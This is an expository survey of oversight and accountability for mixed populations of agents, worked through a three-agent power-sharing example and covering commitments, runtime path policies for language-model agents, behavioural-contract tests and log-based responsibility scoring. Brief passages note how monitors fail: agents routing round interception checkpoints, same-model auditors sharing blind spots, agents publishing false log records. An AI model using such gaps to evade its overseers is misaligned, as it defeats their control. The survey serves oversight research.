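# Consistent Oversight of Different Kinds of Agents in Multi-Agent Systems

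## How agents differ and what it means to hold them to account

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another in a shared environment. An agent is anything that observes part of that environment and chooses actions in it, whether a program, a robot or a person. Engineers use such systems to time traffic signals, balance electricity grids, trade securities and share resources between hospitals. Spreading decisions over many agents lets the system grow and keep working if it loses a few of them, but it also means no single agent decides the outcome. A shortage or a price cartel can result from a dozen separate choices, each sensible from that agent's position. Whoever oversees the system then has to find out which agents to question and what to change.

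Agents are harder to hold to account when they differ from one another. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Alqithami (2025) cites Michael Wooldridge's textbook *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* in noting that agents can differ in learning algorithm, objectives, resources and computational limits. Alqithami writes that a method of accountability "must accommodate these differences while preserving consistent oversight and interpretability across the system". These two requirements are in tension because accommodating a difference means treating agents differently somewhere, and the sentence doesn't specify what should stay the same.

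### Policies, norms and a small example

An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns its observations into actions. It may be a few lines of handwritten code or millions of numbers set by training, and it may be partly random. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups that mix people and machines, uses one definition of agent for fixed-rule programs, learned policies, language models and human beings. For a language model, the agent's internal state includes the context window (the text the model has in front of it), and an action comes from sampling one piece of text after another. For a person, the paper assumes a policy that stays fixed throughout a decision period and that nobody else knows. A definition this broad lets one rule cover every agent, but it doesn't help an overseer find out what any agent's policy is.

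Agents usually act under partial observability, meaning each sees only part of the environment's state. The overseer's view is also partial. The enlarged version of Alqithami's 2025 paper, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, assumes that packets get lost, clocks drift and privacy filters remove data, so every record an overseer holds is a noisy sample of what happened.

A norm is a stated rule about conduct that an agent can keep or break. Alqithami writes it as a function

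$$\phi : \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{A}_N \rightarrow \{\text{safe}, \text{violate}\},$$

which takes the state of the environment and the actions of all $N$ agents and returns a verdict. (Researchers also use "norm" for a habit that emerges among agents without anyone stating it, such as hoarding. An overseer may well want to stop such a habit, but needs a stated rule to judge it by.) Because the function takes everyone's actions at once, an agent may be unable to tell from its own position whether it is in breach.

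Suppose that three agents share a power supply of 10 units per time step. A microcontroller running tabular Q-learning, a simple learning method, operates a water pump and tries to keep a tank full. A fixed-rule program, written years ago, runs a cold store and requests 1 unit for each full degree the temperature is above a set point, up to 5 units. A cloud-hosted language-model agent (a large language model with access to tools) charges delivery vans and tries to have them ready by morning at the lowest cost. Demand is the sum of the three requests, and when it exceeds 10 units, at least one agent gets less than it requested. Under the one norm that applies to all three, no agent may take more than 4 units in a step when demand exceeds 10.

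If the pump takes 5 units while the others ask for 3 and 2, demand is 10 and the pump complies with the norm. If the others ask for 4 and 2, demand is 11 and taking the same 5 units breaks the norm, although the pump's own sensor readings may have been identical both times. Compliance also doesn't guarantee a good result. If three agents ask for 4 units each, demand is 12 and the supply falls two units short, even though no agent has broken the norm.

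### What each difference takes away from the overseer

When agents use different learning algorithms, the overseer has no common object to inspect. Tabular Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for each pair of situation and action, the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards, with later reward counting for less. After each step, the agent moves the entry it used slightly towards the reward it just received plus the discounted best entry for the new situation. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another to learn more. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard learner in Alqithami's larger set of simulations, trains a neural network that gives each action a probability. It raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that brought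 less. It keeps each new policy close to the last one by removing the incentive to push a probability beyond a set ratio of its old value.

An engineer can read the cold store's code and print the pump's table. An engineer can also print the weights of a PPO network, but few people would learn much from them. The company behind a cloud-hosted model may reveal none of its internals, which leaves the overseer with only black-box access, meaning that it sees what the agent does but not its code, weights or internal states. Alqithami concludes that a method meant for every agent should rely only on observable events. Evidence about an agent that learns can also go out of date. Last month's record of the pump describes a policy that the pump has since replaced, whereas the cold store still runs the program it ran last month.

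Some papers use the word "heterogeneous" more narrowly. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses it for agents built on different large language models. Those agents may differ a good deal in knowledge and reasoning, but an overseer can ask each of them the same question in English, which it cannot do with the pump.

Where objectives differ, the overseer can no longer infer purpose from conduct. Alqithami models an agent's reward as

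$$r_i = r_i^{\text{private}} + \lambda\, r^{\text{social}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

so that an agent with $\lambda = 0$ gains nothing from sparing the others a shortage. A draw of 5 units might be the pump trying out an action, the cold store protecting its stock or the van charger exploiting a cheap hour. None of these involves malice or malfunction, and agents that simply pursue their own reward can still exhaust a common resource between them. The overseer may not even know the objectives. In the open systems that Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, have in mind, different organisations may control the agents and the agents may have different goals.

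Agents with little memory, bandwidth or battery power leave less evidence because they cannot record and send everything they do. Alqithami's design caps accountability traffic at 128 bytes per link per step and limits accountability tasks to 5% of each agent's processing. The smallest devices run a 32-kilobyte logging program. More capable agents may volunteer further data, such as the scores their policy gave to each possible action. Alqithami notes that this narrows the uncertainty about who caused what. The best-equipped agents therefore leave the clearest record, which can clear them or count against them, depending on whether they kept the norm.

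Computational limits restrict how much an agent can work out before it has to act, so an overseer of different kinds of agents has no common standard for what each could have done. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes. A passenger who arrives after 25 has no grounds for complaint, even though 20 was possible, because people expect adequate performance from one another, not the best conceivable. When agents differ, it is hard to say what is adequate. The overseer sets its threshold by what it believes is achievable, while the agent plans under its actual constraints. For example, a language model may be able to forecast a busy hour from the delivery schedule, but a microcontroller with a table of a few hundred entries probably cannot.

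In practice these differences tend to occur together, since a device with little memory will usually also use a simple algorithm. Their effects have not been measured as well as one would like. Alqithami describes real deployments as mixtures of microcontrollers, old rule-based programs and cloud-hosted neural networks, but the enlarged paper describes experiments with only PPO-based learners and a non-learning clamp that cuts off excessive requests.

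### Accountability as a relation between two parties

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability, in the narrow sense that most public administration researchers use, as a relation between two parties. One must explain and justify its conduct to the other, which can ask questions, pass judgement and bring about consequences. The first party is the account-giver, and the second is the overseer.

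Accountability has a reputation for being a vague term. Cranefield and Oren cite a review by Marcel Kaba that found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations. Schillemans (2013) is more hopeful in *The Public Accountability Review*. Only about half of the 210 papers he reviewed, from six disciplines, formally defined the term, but roughly three quarters of those definitions fell within a common core. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to authors studying different parts of accountability, such as annual reports, sanctions or scandals.

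Part of that core is a process with three phases, which Cranefield and Oren take over for software agents:

1. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct.
2. In the debating phase, the overseer asks for more and the account-giver answers, justifies and defends what it did.
3. In the judgment phase, the overseer reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose a sanction.

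Holding an agent to account can lead to sanctions. Following work by Elizabeth Gibbons on public services, Cranefield and Oren add that it can also lead to correcting the error, compensating those it harmed and changing procedures so that it does not recur. They also say that, before anyone asks for an account, the agent must have kept a record of the situation it faced, the options it considered and the result of its choice.

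The accountability process developed among people, and some kinds of machines fit it better than others. Suppose the pump, the cold store and the van charger each took more than 4 units at some point during a week of shortages. Meter readings can supply the information phase for all three. In the debate phase, the cold store's maintainer can point to the line of code responsible, and the van charger's language model can give a fluent answer that may or may not describe how it really chose. The pump can't answer, so a person has to use its table to answer for it. The machines also differ in the judgment phase, because a loss of reward will eventually change the pump's table but won't change the cold store's program. Cranefield and Oren propose research towards agents that can take part in all three phases themselves, which the pump can't do.

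Responsibility is one of three neighbouring ideas that often stand in for accountability. It can be forward-looking, for a task somebody has taken on, or backward-looking, for causing an outcome. Backward-looking responsibility does not imply that anyone must answer for the outcome. Cranefield and Oren repeat Melvin Dubnick's example of a bus passenger who leaves a seat free between two strangers, who later marry. The passenger helped to cause the marriage, but nobody will call him to account for it. The opposite case occurs in management practice, where several people do the work and one person answers for it.

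*Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, defines transparency as the availability of relevant information about something to an observer. By itself, transparency serves only the information phase. Jonathan Fox, whose work on public institutions Cranefield and Oren discuss, argues that even a soft form of accountability requires the power to demand answers as well as published information, and that the full form also requires the power to sanction or compensate.

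Interpretability concerns understanding. For Woodgate and colleagues, an agent is interpretable to an observer to the extent that what the observer sees of it reduces uncertainty about it or improves predictions. In oversight, the word also covers the methods that give such understanding, whether they examine an agent's internals or build a faithful simpler model of it. A company could publish every weight of its model without helping its customers understand it, which would be transparency without interpretability. An overseer can also establish that the van charger took 6 units during a shortage, and act on that, without knowing why the model did so. This is still accountability, though it is thin because there is little to debate.

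### Three things that "uniform" can mean

Oversight of different kinds of agents can be uniform in its rules, in the evidence it requires or in its error rates. If the rules are the same, every agent faces the 4-unit limit. If the required evidence is the same, the overseer needs the same kind and amount of proof before it declares any agent in breach. If the error rates are the same, every agent that keeps the norm runs the same risk of being falsely accused, and every agent that breaks it has the same chance of going undetected.

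Applying the same rule to the same kind of evidence can conflict with keeping error rates equal across agents. Assume that demand exceeds 10 and that the overseer knows it. The van charger's meter is exact. The pump's cheap meter reads one unit too high 10% of the time, one unit too low 10% of the time and correctly otherwise. Both agents take exactly 4 units, as the norm allows. If the overseer flags any single reading above 4, it never wrongly accuses the van charger but wrongly accuses the pump in 10% of steps.

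The overseer could ask the pump for three readings per step and flag it only when at least two exceed 4. If the meter's errors are independent, the chance of a false accusation falls to

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8%, and when the pump really takes 5 units the overseer misses it equally often. The error rates have moved closer together, but the weakest device on the site now has to send three times as much data as the strongest. Alternatively, the overseer could keep to one reading and allow the pump a margin, flagging it only above 5. False accusations then stop altogether. But a pump that takes 5 units escapes nine times out of ten, so in effect it enjoys a looser rule than the van charger.

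A better meter would remove the conflict. Until someone pays for one, the overseer has to choose what to hold constant. Alqithami's design implies that all agents should follow the same norms and supply the same minimum record, and that those that can send extra data should do so. Error rates can then vary with the equipment. Alqithami's limit on false alarms applies to the detector for each norm across the whole system, so it does not guarantee that the pump and the van charger are equally likely to be wrongly accused.

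## Judging every agent by shared rules and its observed conduct

The oldest approach in the multi-agent literature is to hold every agent to the same rules, written so that an overseer can apply them without looking inside any agent. It comes from work on open systems, where different organisations contribute the agents. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, calls such agents autonomous because their users are independent of one another, and heterogeneous because their designers work independently. The company that built the van charger has no reason to show the charger's model to the owner of the pump. A rule that the owners of both devices can check has to refer to events they can both see.

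### Public commitments in place of private beliefs

Munindar Singh first made the argument in 1998, about the languages that software agents use to exchange messages. The leading languages defined a message by the mental states behind it. In France Télécom's Arcol, one agent could inform another of something only if the first agent believed it and could establish that the second did not.

Suppose the van charger tells the pump that demand will exceed 10 units at noon. To check whether the message was proper in Arcol's sense, someone has to establish what both agents believe. The pump holds a table of estimated rewards, with no entry about noon. One engineer could decide that the pump expects a shortage whenever its table favours filling the tank early. Another could choose a different test that also fits the numbers. Singh holds that current theories don't determine an agent's beliefs and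 intentions uniquely, even for someone who knows how the agent works. A rule about beliefs therefore can't bind other people's agents, since nobody could show that an agent had broken it. Researchers have since built tools for reading some neural networks, but these tools need the network's weights, which the van charger's vendor doesn't share.

Singh's alternative starts from conventions. At an auction a raised hand counts as a bid, and in an online shop a click on "submit" counts as authorising a payment, whatever the person had in mind. In the same way, a message between agents can create a social commitment, which Singh writes as

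$$C(x, y, G, p).$$

Here the debtor $x$ makes a commitment with content $p$ to the creditor $y$, and $G$ is the group or system in which they interact.

Suppose that at step 20 the van charger promises the pump that it will take at most 2 units in each of steps 21 to 25. The message creates the commitment, regardless of what went on in the language model that produced it. The site's meter readings then determine whether the van charger has kept the commitment. If all five readings are 2 or less, the van charger discharges it at the end of step 25. If the meter shows 3 units in step 23, the van charger has violated the commitment at that moment, and low readings in steps 24 and 25 don't repair the violation. A debtor may also cancel a commitment, but Singh makes this subject to metacommitments, which are commitments about commitments. For example, the site might require an agent that withdraws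 a promise to give one step's notice and to let the creditor draw first in the next shortage.

This promise needs its deadline. Singh's own formula for a promise requires only that its content come true at some point in the actual future, so an overseer with a finite record could never establish that such a promise was broken, even though it could confirm that one was kept.

Norms that mention intent, such as a site rule against requesting power an agent doesn't intend to use, are harder to fit into this approach. Singh accounts for intent by following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and treating the sender of every message as publicly committed to three claims: that the message is true, that the sender is sincere and that the sender is entitled to send it. Other agents can then challenge the sender's sincerity, for instance by pointing to two contradictory messages it sent at about the same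 time. But Singh concedes that agents in an open system cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere, and he leaves sincerity out of the part of the semantics meant for building and checking protocols.

The site could replace its norm with one about conduct: no agent may leave more than 1 requested unit unused in three steps out of ten. This would catch an agent that over-requests to keep the others out, but also the pump when rain fills the tank early. It would miss an agent that burns off the surplus to avoid a violation. The new norm is checkable because it differs from the original, and no choice of thresholds will make the two equivalent, since the same conduct can serve many goals.

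### From norms to verdicts

A commitment like the van charger's binds one agent to another. Alexander Artikis, Marek Sergot and Jeremy Pitt applied the same public approach to whole societies of agents, which they called norm-governed systems. They distinguish what an agent can physically do, what it has the institutional power to do and what it is permitted to do. Any of the three agents on the site can send a message declaring a shortage, but if only the site controller has the power to declare one, messages from the other two don't change the rules in force. The pump can physically draw 5 units in a shortage, but it isn't permitted to. The rules specify which events make a fact true and which make it false, and the fact holds in between. A program can then work out from a list of events which powers, permissions and obligations each agent had at any moment.

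Electronic institutions, a related line of work modeled on the auction house, make many violations impossible. An intermediary program sits between each agent and the others and passes on only the messages that the rules allow at that point, so a late bid, for example, never reaches the auctioneer. A norm-governed system, by contrast, can let an agent break a rule and deal with the breach afterwards.

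The power site could either prevent excess draws or detect them afterwards. It owns the supply line, so it could fit each connection with a limiter that caps draws at 4 units whenever demand exceeds 10. The limiter would work on all three agents without their help. But it would need to know total demand before any power flowed, and it couldn't tell a cold store whose stock is about to spoil from one on its ordinary cycle. Detection afterwards lets the cold store take 5 units and justify doing so, but by then another agent has gone short. Duties to act are also hard to enforce by prevention, because a limiter can't make an agent send a report it owes.

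For detection, the site's norm becomes a rule over two kinds of event, requests and draws:

$$\text{violation}_i(t) \iff \sum_{j} \text{request}_j(t) > 10 \ \text{ and } \ \text{draw}_i(t) > 4.$$

The following trace lists the agents in the order pump, cold store, van charger.

| Step | Requests | Demand | Draws | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 4 | 9 | 3, 2, 4 | no violation |
| 2 | 5, 3, 2 | 10 | 5, 3, 2 | no violation |
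| 3 | 5, 4, 2 | 11 | 5, 3, 2 | pump |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4, 3, 3 | no violation |
| 5 | 4, 3, 6 | 13 | 3, 2, 5 | van charger |

The rule does not depend on an agent's algorithm, objective or memory. If the owner replaced the pump's table with a neural network, the same draws would produce the same verdicts.

It seems unfair to find the pump in breach at step 3 if it had no access to the others' requests. *Assume-guarantee* contracts, an older engineering tool, address this by splitting a rule into what the environment must supply and what the agent must then do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies them to the tool calls of language-model agents. In its example, a policy service must provide valid authorisation information, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. On the power site, the assumption would be that the controller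 announces total demand before any agent draws power. If that announcement fails in step 3, the pump is not in breach, and the same exception applies to the van charger in step 5.

The table also assumes a complete record, which monitors seldom have. Missing data about one agent can lead a monitor to misjudge another. Suppose the van charger's packets go missing in steps 2 and 3, so that the monitor has neither its requests nor its draws. In both steps the pump visibly takes 5 units, and the known requests add up to 8 and then 9. Whether the pump broke the norm depends on the missing data. A strict monitor, which reports every possible violation, reports the pump both times and is wrong about step 2. A cautious monitor, which reports a violation only if there would be one whatever the missing values were, reports nothing and misses the violation in step 3.

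Observing one more event may be enough to settle a case. If no agent draws more than it requests, and the monitor receives the van charger's meter readings but not its requests, then a draw of 2 units in step 3 implies a request of at least 2. Demand is therefore at least 11, and the pump's violation is certain. In step 2 the same reading shows only that demand was at least 10, so the cautious monitor is right not to report a violation. The site could instead rewrite the norm to use what it can easily observe, forbidding draws above 4 whenever the supply line carries its full 10 units. That rule can be applied without seeing any requests, but it would also make the pump's draw a violation in step 2, when every agent got what it asked for.

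### Who may ask whom for an account

A verdict against the pump does not settle who may ask it to account for its conduct. In *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) write this into the organisation's rules. An agent joins by explicitly taking responsibility for tasks, and in doing so accepts that certain other agents may question it about them. Each accountability agreement names the agent that may ask, the agent that must answer, the task, the condition that permits a request and a template for the reply. When the first agent uses its permission to ask, the second must give an account in the agreed form.

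The model also protects the agent that has to answer for a task by requiring that it have control over the task and be aware of the situation it will account for. A supervising agent can answer for others' work by collecting accounts from them, but the chain of accounts has to end with an agent that took responsibility for the work.

Baldoni and colleagues implemented the model for a factory cell in which five devices, including a feed belt, a press and a rotary robot, forge metal plates. When the supplier reports a delay, the rotary robot asks the feed belt how many plates remain. The organisation's software turns the request into an obligation, and the feed belt replies with the number. The robot slows the cell to 70% of full speed if ten or fewer plates remain, slows it to 30% if fewer than five remain, and stops it if one or none remains. In a second case, the lifting table fails to rise,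 and the robot asks which of the table's motors has stopped so that it can send for a repair. Baldoni and colleagues point out that without such exchanges, an agent that couldn't do its task would be treated as a violator and sanctioned, and nobody would look into the cause.

Fixed templates suit a mixed population of agents. The pump can't justify its actions, but a few lines of code beside it could report the tank level and the pump's last three draws, and the van charger could use the same template. However, the exchange covers only questions that a designer foresaw. The agreement also doesn't ensure that answers are true, and the rotary robot adjusts its speed to whatever number the feed belt sends. Nor does the agreement let the questioner punish an agent, since Baldoni and colleagues intend the account to be used for repair.

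### Path policies for language-model agents

Language-model agents are harder to judge because they may take different steps each time they do the same task. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore proposes grading each whole run against a contract that allows any outcome in a stated class. An agent can satisfy such a contract by solving the problem, declining with a qualified answer, or passing the case to somebody else.

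*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes judging an agent by its execution path, the sequence of steps it has taken so far. A database query and an email to an outside address may each be harmless, but a query that returns confidential records followed by such an email may be a leak. Ordinary access control can't catch this because it permits or forbids each type of action without regard to what came before. An instruction in the prompt makes the leak less likely but can't block it.

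They define a compliance policy (a rule for the overseer, not the agent's own policy) as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1].$$

The function for policy $j$ takes the agent's identity $A$, its path so far $P_i$, its proposed action $s^*$ and a shared record $\Sigma$ covering all agents. It returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor who later gives it the same inputs gets the same score. Some policies return only 0 or 1. For example, one returns 1 if the agent is about to handle personal data and its path contains no check for personal data. Other policies can return values in between, such as one that scores an outgoing message by dividing the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data accessed so far by the maximum level.

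The site's norm fits this form easily. The policy returns 1 if the proposed draw exceeds 4 and demand in $\Sigma$ is above 10, and otherwise 0. It needs $\Sigma$ because no agent's own path contains the others' requests. The fit is worse for a policy that compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's definition with the one on file and treats any difference as a violation, because every legitimate change then requires a new registration. If the definition includes the pump's table, the pump would have to register again almost every time it learned something, but without the table, the check ignores the part of the pump that determines its actions.

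Kaptein and colleagues prefer to evaluate an action before it happens, since a later check can only record the damage. They accept that an organisation must rely on later checks when an outside service supplies logs but no way to intercept actions. Interception covers only the actions that pass through the checkpoint, and an agent that can write and run code may find a way round it. *SARC* (2026) starts instead with each type of constraint and considers where in an agent's loop of planning and acting an overseer can enforce it.

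Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. One formula in it also needs care. To get the probability that an action violates at least one policy, it combines the separate scores as

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

This is correct if the violations are independent. Two policies that each give a probability of 0.5 yield a combined probability of 0.75, but if both respond to the same possible leak, the correct probability is still 0.5.

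Delegation opens another gap, because the van charger could hand its work to two sub-agents that draw 3 units each. Together they would draw 6 units without either breaking a limit of 4 units per agent. *Agent Contracts* (2026) closes this gap for resources such as computing time and money. Its conservation laws require the budgets an agent passes on to total no more than its own. The same approach would work for electricity, as long as the overseer knows which agent delegated to which.

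### Behavioural contracts and what the tests found

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) experimentally tests a framework in which each contract lists preconditions, invariants that must hold throughout a session, limits on the agent's authority and steps for recovery. A single violation of a hard constraint is a breach, but a violation of a soft constraint is tolerable if the agent recovers in time. Because language models behave partly at random, the standard is statistical and has three parameters, $p$, $\delta$ and $k$. The agent must get through a session without any hard violation with probability at least $p$. With at least the same probability, whenever its soft compliance score falls more than $\delta$ below the maximum, it must return to within $\delta$ of the maximum in at most $k$ steps.

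The main test covered seven language models from six vendors, each acting as a financial adviser in 60 six-turn sessions, half of them under the contract. Agents under the contract saw its rules in their prompt and could revise an answer once if it broke a soft rule. GPT-4o-mini, itself one of the seven models tested, judged every turn against 12 constraints. Hard compliance averaged 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without it, and the difference was statistically significant for only two models, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Soft violations were more frequent with the contract, averaging 6.15 per session compared with 0.10 without it.

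Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, in which the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unseen. That is hard to accept, because Bhardwaj also ran the recordings of the sessions without a contract through the same evaluator, which should have found six hidden violations in each session if they were there. Perhaps the rules in the prompt made the agents' answers worse by the soft criteria, or perhaps the evaluation treated the two sets of sessions differently in a way the design was meant to prevent. The test shows a small gain on hard constraints and no evidence that contracts reduce soft violations.

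The same contract also worked better for some models than others. In 12-turn sessions, a corrective prompt restored soft compliance every time for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, half the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3. Shared rules can also interfere with other safeguards. Words such as "prohibited" in the contract's text triggered the cloud platform's default content filter, which blocked 40 to 60% of legitimate sessions, so Bhardwaj had to switch to a less restrictive setting.

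The framework's original guarantees for chains of agents came from multiplying the agents' reliabilities. This is valid only if one agent's failures are independent of another's once the handover between them complies with the contract. A follow-up paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), tested this assumption in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to a second, and scored them with fixed code instead of a language-model judge. (This Singh is Garima Singh, not the author of the argument about commitments.) When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed.

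Overlapping failures greatly weaken oversight when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose each agent fails in 10% of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1% of missions. With the measured overlap, the probability $b$ that both fail satisfies $b = 0.9\,(0.2 - b)$, which gives about 9.5%, so the second agent catches almost none of the first's failures. Replacing one copy with a different model significantly reduced the association between failures, but choosing that model from another vendor brought no further significant reduction. On the power site, a second copy of the van charger's model would probably audit the first poorly. A short fixed-rule program that adds up requests and compares draws with 4 shares none of the model's blind spots, although the experiment did not test such a pairing.

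## Keeping one event log and computing each agent's responsibility from it

Shared rules let an overseer identify who broke a norm, but some harm occurs without a breach, as when the three agents on the power site each ask for 4 units and the supply falls short. To explain the shortage, the overseer has to examine what each agent did earlier and how the others reacted. The overseer can do this for every kind of agent by having them all write to the same event log, a time-ordered record of their actions and messages, and calculating each agent's share of responsibility from it.

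The most complete attempt at this is the Adaptive Accountability Framework, which Alqithami published in October 2025 and enlarged in March 2026. The 2025 paper describes the log and mentions a responsibility measure $R(A_i)$ for each agent, but gives no formula. The enlarged version adds formulas, proofs and many more simulations. Agents send short records to the log, a statistical test links records that seem to have influenced one another, and a formula converts the links into shares of responsibility. A separate detector signals when there is something to explain.

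### What each agent writes to the log

At the end of each step, every agent publishes a 40-byte record. It contains a 16-byte hash of what the agent observed, a 16-byte hash of what it did, and eight bytes for the step number, the agent's identity and its reward. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string. The same input always gives the same string, a slightly different input gives an unrelated one, and the only way to recover the input from the string is by guessing. Each agent keeps its recent raw data in a local buffer. An investigator can later ask the pump's controller what the pump drew at step 40, hash the figure it provides, and compare the result with the log.

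Records travel from neighbour to neighbour until they reach a server, which combines their hashes step by step into a single root hash. Any change to an old record changes the root. Every 256 steps the server signs the root and sends it to the agents, so nobody can alter an old record undetected.

This protects a record from later changes but doesn't ensure that the record is true. If a dishonest pump draws 5 units and publishes the hash of 4, its false report becomes permanent. The site could avoid this by having the meter, rather than the agent, publish the draw. Alqithami allows for Byzantine agents, which may deviate from their expected behaviour in any way, but leaves to future work tests against agents that fake causal links.

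Because the record is small, devices with little computing power can take part by running a 32-kilobyte logging program. They send at most two records per step over each link, and the servers do the heavier calculations. Alqithami timed the main operations on a Cortex-A55, a processor common in cheap phones. A hash took 2.9 microseconds and one test of influence took 27.4 microseconds. A microcontroller is much slower, and Alqithami concedes that some industrial controllers may need a smaller implementation or special hardware.

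Alqithami's storage estimate contains an arithmetic error. For 100 agents, the formula gives $40 \times 100 + 32 \times 8 \times 8 = 6{,}048$ bytes per step, but the paper reports 79 kilobytes. A million steps would then take about 6 gigabytes, not the reported 492 megabytes. That could still fit in the 16 gigabytes of server memory that Alqithami has in mind.

The reward field is a more serious problem for a mixed population. The pump has a reward because Q-learning requires one. The cold store's program has none, and the van charger's language model probably receives none while it works, so somebody would have to invent a number for each. The later stages rely a good deal on the reward.

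### Linking events that influence one another

The server next decides which earlier events influenced a new one. It compares each new record with the eight most recent upstream events, using a test that the economist Clive Granger devised to establish whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. To test whether the van charger influences the cold store, an analyst predicts the cold store's series from its own past, then predicts it again with the van charger's past added. The test statistic is

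$$F = \frac{(E_0 - E_1)/m}{E_1/d},$$

where $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the sums of squared prediction errors without and with the van charger's data, $m$ is the number of past values added, and $d$ is the number of observations to spare after fitting. If $F$ exceeds a threshold, the server draws an edge from the earlier event to the later one. Over time the edges form a graph of apparent influence.

A Granger test can show that one agent's actions help predict another's even when neither agent influences the other. On hot days, for example, the delivery company might charge its vans early, and the cold store might warm up an hour later. The van charger's requests would then help predict the cold store's. Alqithami accepts the test as an approximation because an overseer can't run experiments on a system while it is working.

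It is also unclear what data the test can use once the agents have hashed their actions. Draws of 4 and 5 units have unrelated hashes, so a regression on the hashes would find no pattern. The reward is the only measured quantity the record stores unhashed. That may be enough in a simulated game where the reward is mostly the units an agent received, but at the power site two of the three agents have no natural reward. Alqithami's hashes use a secret key, and an overseer who holds it could recover the pump's draw by trying every whole number from 0 to 5, but this method won't recover the text of a language model's message.

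Alqithami tries to limit false edges with a threshold that rises over time, $h_t = h_0 + \sqrt{2 \log t}$. According to the theorem, the probability that a false edge ever enters the graph is at most $e^{-h_0^2/2}$, so $h_0 = 4.89$ should keep it below 1 in 100,000. The printed proof doesn't establish this bound, for two reasons.

The proof bounds the chance of a false edge at step $t$ by $e^{-h_0^2/2}/t$ and sums the bounds over all steps as if $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ equaled 1, but that series grows without limit. The mistake is easy to repair by restoring the cross term $2h_0\sqrt{2\log t}$, which comes from squaring $h_t$ and which the proof drops. The series then sums to at most $1 + 1/h_0^2$, or about 1.04, so the corrected bound is only about 4% larger than the claimed one.

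The other, more damaging mistake is that the proof assumes large values of $F$ are exponentially rare. The statistic has only one denominator degree of freedom ($d = 1$), which leaves a single spare observation for estimating all the noise, so very large values are common. With $m = 8$ and $d = 1$, it exceeds 4.89 by chance about 34% of the time. Even at step 2,000, when the threshold has risen to about 8.8, the statistic exceeds it by chance in roughly a quarter of tests. (The proof's notation suggests dividing the statistic by eight, which would lower the 34% to about 12%.) The proof also counts one test per step, while a system of 100 agents would run up to 800.

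With unlimited observations behind each test, the chance of exceeding 4.89 falls to about 5 in a million, so the method may work with longer series. But slow devices and lossy links make long series harder to collect, and old data become less relevant when a pump keeps learning.

### Turning influence into shares of responsibility

To calculate responsibility for an event $e$, the server finds every path in the graph that starts with an action by agent $i$ and ends at $e$. A path with $|p|$ edges counts for $0.8^{|p|}$, so nearby causes weigh more than distant ones. The agent's share is its total divided by everyone's total:

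$$\rho_i(e) = \frac{\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_i(e)} 0.8^{|p|}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_j(e)} 0.8^{|p|}}.$$

Suppose the site runs short of power at step 10. The van charger took extra power at step 7, the cold store raised its request at step 8, and the pump raised its request at step 9. The tests link the van charger's action to the cold store's and the pump's, the cold store's action to the pump's, and the pump's action to the shortage.

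| Agent | Paths to the shortage | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | pump → shortage | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Cold store | cold store → pump → shortage | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Van charger | van charger → pump → shortage; van charger → cold store → pump → shortage | 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.152 | 0.44 |

The van charger ranks first although it acted earliest and has no direct link to the shortage. Its lead depends on the edge from the van charger to the cold store. If that edge is false, caused by the hot weather, removing it puts the pump first with a share of 0.38 and leaves each of the others with 0.31. Alqithami's framework penalizes the agents with the highest scores over the last 25 steps, so a single false edge could cause it to penalize the wrong agent.

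Missing edges have the same effect. Alqithami gives a theorem that the scores settle even if the network loses 20% of records, and argues that this holds because the server eventually observes every path. But in the same proof, the server tests each edge only once. If each edge has a 20% chance of being lost, a path of three edges is incomplete with probability $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. The proof uses $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, which is the probability of losing all three. An investigator may still recover lost records from the agents' buffers, but the theorem doesn't show that the automatic scores will correct themselves.

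The score also depends on how many separate actions the log records for the same conduct. If the van charger carries out the same decision through two tool calls instead of one, and the tests link both calls to the same later events, it has four paths instead of two. Its share rises from 0.44 to 0.62, although it used no more power. Language-model agents often split a decision into many calls, while the pump performs one action per step. The formula treats all agents identically, but what counts as one action differs between them, so the shares are hard to compare across different kinds of agent.

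Alqithami's paper contains a second formula, which gives different answers. It follows the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. The formula considers every order in which the agents could join one at a time, and each agent's share is the fraction of orders in which the event first occurs when that agent joins. If the shortage required both the pump and the van charger but not the cold store, the pump and the van charger receive one half each and the cold store receives nothing. The path formula still gives the cold store 0.25, because a path connects its action to the shortage.

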